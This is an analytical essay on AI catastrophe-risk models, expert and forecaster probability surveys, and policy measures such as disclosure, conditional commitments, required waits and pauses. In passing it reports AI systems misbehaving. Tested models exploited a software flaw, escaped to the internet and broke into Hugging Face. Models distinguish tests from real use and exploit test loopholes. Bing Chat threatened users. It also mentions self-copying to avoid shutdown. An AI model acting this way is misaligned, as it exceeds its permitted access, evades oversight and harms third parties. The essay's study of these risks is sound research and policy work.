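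| Is unlike anything before it | Analogies, comparable changes in history and structural arguments | Only the quality of the reasoning |

Today's AI systems belong in the second row, so people can partly test whether training produces the intended aims. Barrett and his colleagues put the book's superintelligence in the last row, where no one can check either the conclusion or the argument against experience. The evidence for the seven premises is therefore uneven. Someone could be confident about the premise on training and still have little evidence about whether a superintelligence would defeat every attempt to stop it.

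The table also helps to locate the main disagreement, which is whether the history of earlier technologies is good evidence about future AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barnett and his coauthors, in effect treat it as good evidence, because they see future AI as another technology like electricity or cars. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different because no earlier technology has tried to mislead the people who work on it. The first view seems better for the next few generations of AI, which will probably share much with the current one. The second is more plausible for systems that far surpass people, and nobody knows how many generations away those are.

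Barrett and his colleagues are a little generous to the power-seeking model. They borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is not literally true but is close enough to be useful, such as a frictionless surface. One of their candidates is treating AI systems trained by trial and reward as if they had the goal of seeking power. An engineer can measure how far a real surface is from frictionless, but nobody can yet make the equivalent measurement for power-seeking. The assumption is useful for designing safeguards but a poor basis for predicting what a particular system will do.

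### Acceptance, pursuit and hedging

Neither model merits acceptance as a whole. There is good reason to accept the power-seeking model's claims that current training doesn't reliably make AI systems behave as their developers intend and that developers can't fully check the result. The prediction of near-certain catastrophe in Yudkowsky and Soares's version is far from meriting acceptance, because it depends on several claims about systems that nobody has observed. Carlsmith's conclusion that the risk is serious depends on much less, and someone can reasonably agree with it while thinking that the catastrophe will probably never happen.

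The normal-technology model is probably the best available description of how businesses and public bodies are adopting AI, and it is worth accepting for that purpose. A government could sensibly use it to plan job training for the next few years. The model isn't yet worth accepting as an account of what much more capable systems will do, because the evidence that people can control such systems comes from weaker ones. The incidents of 2026 showed that even these weaker systems can get access nobody meant to give them.

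Both models are worth pursuing. Researchers can study whether unintended behavior becomes rarer or better hidden as AI systems get more capable, and whether organizations wait for proof of reliability before they hand over control. Both sides have been able to fit most of what has happened so far into their accounts, so each would strengthen its case by saying now which results would change its mind.

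Hedging against a risk requires much less confidence in the risk model than accepting the model does. A small precaution against a very large loss may be justified even if the probability of the loss is 1 percent or lower. To put the probability below 1 percent, a person would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the power-seeking model fails somewhere, and the existing evidence doesn't justify such confidence. The argument isn't a Pascal's mugging, because systems in use today provide direct evidence for one of the model's central premises. Hedging is therefore justified now, though the case for it weakens as the precautions become more demanding.

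It is also worth hedging against the possibility that the normal-technology model is right, because a bad response to the power-seeking model could then do great harm. For example, restricting advanced AI development to a few companies or governments might give them the kind of concentrated power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Someone who thinks the power-seeking model is more likely than not to be right still has reason to prefer safeguards that would do little damage if it were wrong.

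## Probability estimates and expert disagreement about AI

Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of "doom" from AI at 99.9 percent, and Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists both figures, along with 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 46 percent from the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Some of the people listed use "doom" to mean only human extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control that people survive. Estimates from groups who answered the same question are more useful.

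### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey. In December 2024, the group wrote to nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading venues the year before. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would, at any point in the future, cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

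A quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, as the writer Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. With so few replies, the result could also depend on who chose to answer. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent before it began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

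Another result of the AI Impacts survey suggests that many respondents hadn't thought their answers through. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to name their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use came first at 11 percent, while only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues think that questions about probabilities hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud that is already happening.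 But the 3 percent figure suggests that many researchers who give a 10 percent estimate don't feel as if they had a one-in-ten chance of dying.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked smaller groups to spend much longer on such questions. In its 2022 tournament, experts on global dangers debated with superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Participants could earn money for persuading one another, but *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a newer panel about the chance that AI would cause more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow AI progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses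 the best people at mental and physical work.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
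| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | 10% |

"Catastrophe" often has a much looser meaning in headlines. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on an MIT study in which $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic by 2030.

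### Why skeptics and worried experts disagree

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

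Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but one of the best would close only about 1 point of the 20-percentage-point gap. The skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

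The groups also agreed more than one might expect. Both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. They disagreed much more about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

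The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the study suggests that this was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. That is a fair point, but the need for long arguments doesn't make them more reliable.

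Ignorance appears to play a larger role in Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. The experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that power and survival help with almost any aim. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) also cites this figure. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look them up. The institute's skeptics barely changed their estimates after spending a median of 80 hours on the project, so knowledge alone won't resolve the disagreement.

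### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 article on their blog AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of three ways to justify a probability works for extinction by AI. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. The second is to deduce the probability from a theory, as astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but there is no agreed theory of what advanced AI will do. The third is subjective judgment, but nobody can check how well people judge events that are unique or extremely rare.

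A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Contests often score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and her penalty will be 0.01², or 0.0001, per question, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. Her record will look excellent even though her estimates are 10,000 times too high.

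Direct evidence shows that small probabilities are hard to state. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000," instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody knows how much less. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

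Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. One reader raises two good objections. The first asks why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The second is that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI likely to increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about something they say nobody can forecast.

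In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the fallacy of arguing that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that the effects of AI were as impossible to foresee as those of the printing press, and that we should go ahead. Alexander asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

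Alexander argues that the starting estimate depends on the comparison, so the rarity of disasters on this scale doesn't by itself justify starting low. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. He is less convincing when he says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. By that rule, the aliens killing everyone, coming to trade and flying past would each have a 50 percent chance, for an impossible total of 150 percent.

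Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat a median of 10 percent as a measurement, or base a policy on the difference between 5 and 10 percent. But Alexander correctly points out that lacking a good estimate doesn't justify assuming a low one. An official who rejects a precaution that would be worthwhile at 2 percent is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not she names a figure. If she can't settle on a figure, she can use the decision rules for ranges of probabilities.

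Forecasts also usually include a guess about what people will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10 percent without new safeguards and 1 percent with them, and is 90 percent sure that governments will require them. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 percent. A government that read this figure and decided that safeguards were unnecessary would then face a risk of 10 percent. The usual survey questions don't separate the risk with safeguards from the risk without them.

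### When equally informed people disagree

The philosopher David Christensen gives a simple example of disagreement between equals. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. On the conciliatory view, each should become much less confident, even the one who got it right, because neither has any independent reason to think that the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends a version in which each person gives the other's opinion as much weight as her own. Thomas Kelly has defended a form of the steadfast view, on which a person who reasoned correctly from the evidence may stay closer to her original answer, because her friend's error doesn't make her own reasoning worse.

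The conciliatory view is clearly right about the restaurant bill, because the friends know each other's record at arithmetic. It is harder to apply to AI, because a worried expert who wants to know whether a skeptic is as reliable as she is has to judge how he reasons about slow change and long arguments, which is part of what they disagree about. Elga accepts that people in tangled disputes like this may not regard their opponents as equals.

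Even so, disagreement makes extreme estimates hard to defend. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.01 percent but admits a 5 percent chance that the concerned group's 20 percent is the right figure. That possibility alone contributes 0.05 × 20, or 1 percentage point, so her estimate should be at least 1 percent. Similarly, someone at 99.9 percent should lower the estimate if she admits a 5 percent chance that a much lower figure is right.

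An outsider with no view of her own might try to split the difference between 0.12 and 20 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent. But she could also average on a scale of odds, by multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.017, or a probability of about 1.7 percent

The ordinary average makes sense if she thinks one group is right but can't tell which. Averaging the odds makes more sense if she thinks both groups are making rough guesses from the same evidence, some too high and some too low. The two methods give figures that differ by a factor of six, though both are far above the skeptics' estimate.

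### What agreement among 241 AI models is worth

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about existential risk from AI. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Answers from the researchers surveyed in 2023 varied much more, with nine-tenths falling between 0 and 70 percent.

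The close agreement among the models' answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be because, according to Kauk, the answers are not independent judgments. The models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys on this question, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers' methods for aligning models may also have made the answers more alike.

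Statisticians can calculate how much shared sources reduce the value of a crowd. If n people are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent judgments:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, 241 judgments are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. At 0.5 they are equivalent to about two, and at 0.9 to hardly more than one. Nobody has measured the correlation here, because nobody knows the right answer, but it is probably high. The models' median matches the researchers' median from December 2024, but the match confirms neither figure if the models were repeating what people had written.

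Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The more expensive models may reason better, or their developers may have trained them differently. Kauk suggests removing published estimates from the training data to see whether the answers change.

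Language models can be good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that some AI systems probably match superforecasters on a benchmark of short-range questions. At least one of those systems looks up recent information and combines several models' forecasts, while Kauk's models had no web access. More importantly, short-range forecasts can soon be checked against events.

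Human experts share sources too. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In 2023, the institute found its concerned group partly through the same movement. The superforecasters also share habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently.

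### Who has been right about AI so far

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

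AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

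"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On a hacking test called Cybench, the median was 20 points too low. Still, the errors Todd describes are mostly in the same direction, and the superforecasters who made the largest ones had also given some of the lowest estimates of risk. That doesn't necessarily mean they are underestimating the danger too.

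A person can be good at extending a trend in test scores but poor at judging the power-seeking model's premises about AI systems' aims and people's ability to stop them, which a forecast of catastrophe also relies on. Hanania makes a similar point in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that people who said AI would improve very fast have been right, but that the disruption many of them also expected hasn't arrived. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters predicted.

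The tournament's results have not shown whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters, either. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

The record on capabilities should still affect estimates of the danger indirectly. Suppose a forecaster adopts the 2026 panel's medians, putting the risk by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and ignores anything in between. If she gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, her overall estimate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent. If the surprises of 2026 raise that chance to 80 percent, her estimate rises to 8.4 percent. She has good evidence for that change, but she can't use test scores to check the 2 and 10 percent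 figures.

Forecasts of smaller accidents would be a closer test, because people will be able to check them. The same panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters were the more worried group on this question, with a median of 70 percent.

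## Choosing measures for AI while the evidence is unsettled

Governments have to choose rules for AI companies long before anyone can check forecasts about 2050 or 2100. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Either mistake is worse if its result, an ineffective measure or a serious harm, is hard to undo.

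### How much proof to demand

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies against it. They called for more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing technology, and for a plan that matches possible policies to different conditions.

There are good reasons to be careful with such policies. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that premature rules can favor large companies that can afford the paperwork, hinder open-source developers, and get in the way of using AI for defense.

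Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can make evidence harder to get. They think the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly spot a chatbot's hostile remarks about a group, but they may miss subtler prejudice in how it describes that group. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

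These biases are real, but Casper and colleagues mainly discuss the ones that make AI look safer than it is. Safety researchers look for failures, and they are probably more likely to publish a striking failure than a test that found none.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have often called for more proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill in similar terms. They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't disclose.

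The five should have disclosed those ties. But similar wording doesn't show that an argument is wrong, since people who oppose a bad law also ask for evidence. It is more useful to ask those who want more evidence what would satisfy them and whether they support rules that would produce it.

Bommasani does fairly well by that test. The 2024 article called for incident reporting and monitoring, though it didn't say what regulators should do about them. Bommasani then helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which treats the evidence dilemma as a real problem for policymakers and not as a reason to wait. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a new organization to gather evidence on AI's progress and effects.

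### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules usually burden developers less and can produce the missing evidence.

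They propose 15 goals for governments:

| Type of goal | Goals |
|---|---|
| A public institution | An institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of advanced models; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks to society; monitoring reports after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
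| Ways to make the documents count | Access for the public (with secrets removed) and for regulators (in full); power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other sources of information | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Much of this is paperwork, but it could change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that is legally required to record risks can't protect itself this way. And if courts can compare its precautions with its rivals' precautions, it has a reason to match the best of them.

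By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and partly adopted five by February 2025. The United States, Britain and Canada had fully adopted only one, the institute. The idea has since gained wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, includes the view that governments could greatly help research by getting leading developers to report more.

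Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the goals would burden developers. They reply that process rules are far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second is that the information might lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

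The answer about cost is convincing for registration, where a badly drawn rule leads to a few unnecessary forms. It is less convincing for risk assessments, which require scarce experts and can themselves be dangerous. When OpenAI tested two of its models on hacking problems in 2026, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to look for the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The answer about stricter rules is right in principle, though a single alarming incident may persuade policymakers more than it should.

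### Commitments with a trigger

Process rules can reveal a danger, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it, perhaps in a hurry and against strong commercial pressure. A conditional commitment settles part of that decision in advance. It works in three steps:

1. A company or government names a trigger, such as an AI model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. Someone tests each new model to see whether it has reached the trigger.
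3. If it has, the company does what it promised, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release.

People who disagree about whether a danger will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. A skeptic has little reason to object to a company's promise to act if the danger appears, because she expects the company will never have to keep it.

In 2025, several companies took precautions without waiting for proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

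Conditional commitments can fail because the trigger comes too late. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, a company tests for it every two months, and the safeguards take six months to build. The ability could then grow for eight months after passing the trigger and reach four times the trigger level before the safeguards are ready. The company should therefore set the trigger at a quarter of the level it considers dangerous.

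The tests may also fail to catch a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

A company may also break its promise. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such commitments are voluntary. A software developer complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and so would never take effect.

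Each of these weaknesses lowers the chance that the commitment works. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the trigger is early enough, a 70 percent chance that the test then works, and a 70 percent chance that the company then keeps its promise. The commitment has a 39 percent chance of working (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). If it prevents half of a loss when it works, it prevents about 20 percent of the loss on average.

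Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* that companies should publish rough commitments before the evidence is settled. A mature science of AI risk could take decades, so he wants companies to develop their safety practices the way they develop their products, by releasing an early version and improving it. Critics should then ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

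This is good advice for a company that wants to improve, but a company that can freely revise its commitments can also raise the trigger just before its next model reaches it. One solution would be to let companies tighten a commitment whenever they like but require outside approval to loosen it.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers for government policy. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues recommend using such milestones to prompt a review, so governments could, for example, revisit their plans once AI systems automate more than half of AI research. A review avoids a foolish automatic response, but if nothing happens by default, officials may look at the evidence and keep waiting. A rule could instead take effect at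 the trigger unless officials publicly explain why it shouldn't.

### Four measures compared

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which had gone public eleven days earlier, so he has a financial interest in the rules. His outline includes versions of the first three measures in the table and rejects the fourth.

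| Measure | Cost | Can people reverse it? | Information gained | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and outside evaluation | Low | Yes, though they can't take back a leaked secret | High, if evaluators get real access | 2% |
| Conditional commitments | Low until a model reaches the trigger | Yes, sometimes too easily | High, since someone must test every model | 5% |
| A required wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Moderate | Yes, it ends by itself | Moderate, since it allows time to study each model | 10% |
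| A general halt | Very high | Partly; work can resume, but the lost time is gone | Mixed; more study of existing systems, none of stronger ones | 40% |

The credences come from the threshold formula, with invented figures. The possible loss is 100 units. The four measures cost 0.1, 1, 1 and 20 units and prevent 5, 20, 10 and 50 percent of the loss, respectively. If the loss were ten times as large, the thresholds would fall to 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 4 percent. Counting all future generations makes the loss larger, so someone who does may support a halt at a credence that seems far too low to someone who counts only people now alive.

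**Disclosure and outside evaluation.** Under Amodei's outline, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports these measures in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he worries that the rules would be too weak. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and he says evaluators so far have had less access than companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. His objection is a reason to give evaluators stronger rights, but outsiders may still learn something from a weak report.

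**Conditional commitments.** Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, so a company couldn't change them itself, but he proposes no figures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He also expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of assessing their risks is undeveloped. A cap is easier to check, but computing power can be a poor guide to danger.

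A required wait would bar a company, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei wants the wait to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the idea but thinks the wait should be longer. In his group's model, a wait that applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle estimates of very wide ranges. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. If it stayed in force, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, according to the model. Anthropic also postponed training its next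 model by at least six weeks, but this would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days because its other research continues.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when one should stop. This assumes that the cliff is close, which many people dispute, but he is right that two weeks is very little. Even two months falls far short of the 17 months of safety research in Gan's example. A short wait is more useful for finding out whether a new model is dangerous than for making it safe.

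Outsiders would also find it hard to check a voluntary wait. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. A required wait would need evaluators who could see what each model was doing, so disclosure has to come first.

**A general halt.** Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Two members of Congress,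 Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have gone further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The question is useful because it separates whether a pause would be good from whether it could work. Early signs of cooperation were poor. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected it and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

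The threshold depends heavily on cooperation between countries. If a halt in one country prevented only 10 percent of the loss because development continued elsewhere, the threshold would be 20 ÷ 10, or 200 percent. On these figures, the halt wouldn't be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Two people can agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about a halt because they differ on whether China would halt too.

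### Building a brake before deciding to use it

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. As Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers want to be able to slow down later and aren't calling for a slowdown now. One signer, Dawn Song, also co-wrote the 2024 article, in which she and her coauthors demanded strong evidence for highly committal policies. The two positions are consistent because preparing to slow down is a much smaller commitment than slowing down.

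The value of such tools comes from keeping an option open. Suppose that an official has a credence of 10 percent in the danger, and that new evidence has a 20 percent chance of raising it to 50 percent and will otherwise lower it to zero. A general halt now would cost 20 units and prevent an expected loss of only 5. But if her credence rose to 50 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of 25 units, for a net gain of 5. She should therefore pay up to 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit today for the ability to call a halt later, even though she opposes one now. (This assumes that a later halt would still prevent half the loss.)

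Some signers have doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools won't become excessive. His concern is fair because an agency with the power to slow all advanced AI research could use that power to protect favored companies. The agency's legal limits therefore need as much thought as the technology.

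### Preparing for failures

Kapoor and colleagues think some AI companies and some of their strongest critics wrongly assume that very capable AI would overcome every obstacle in society. Because of this assumption, these critics rely mainly on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can give society valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies could make their software harder to break into, and health agencies could prepare to detect new diseases sooner.

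They are also less sure that AI will soon take over its own development. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The result could change with the next generation of models, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly.

Resilience helps no matter who or what causes the harm. Good backups are useful against a criminal, an accident or an AI system pursuing its own aims. Building resilience would also do little damage if AI turned out to be the ordinary technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in *AI as Normal Technology*.

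In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that investing in risk prevention isn't enough unless AI improves slowly enough for prevention to keep up. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software gains little if AI systems learn to break into the new version within a month. Resilience also helps least against the worst outcome in the power-seeking model, a permanent loss of control.

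### Planning without an agreed forecast

Sarma and colleagues' report, which RAND published in April 2026, sets out four principles for people who have to plan without knowing when very capable AI will arrive. (Language models wrote most of the text, with people directing and checking them.)

- Treat the shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal that calls for serious contingency planning.
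- Accept that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the question.
- Give priority to investments that are useful in many possible futures, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.
- Match the timing of each response to its subject.

Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous germ is a threat before any company sells it. Help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs or falling wages, but governments need years to prepare the programs that would provide it. Support for research and innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

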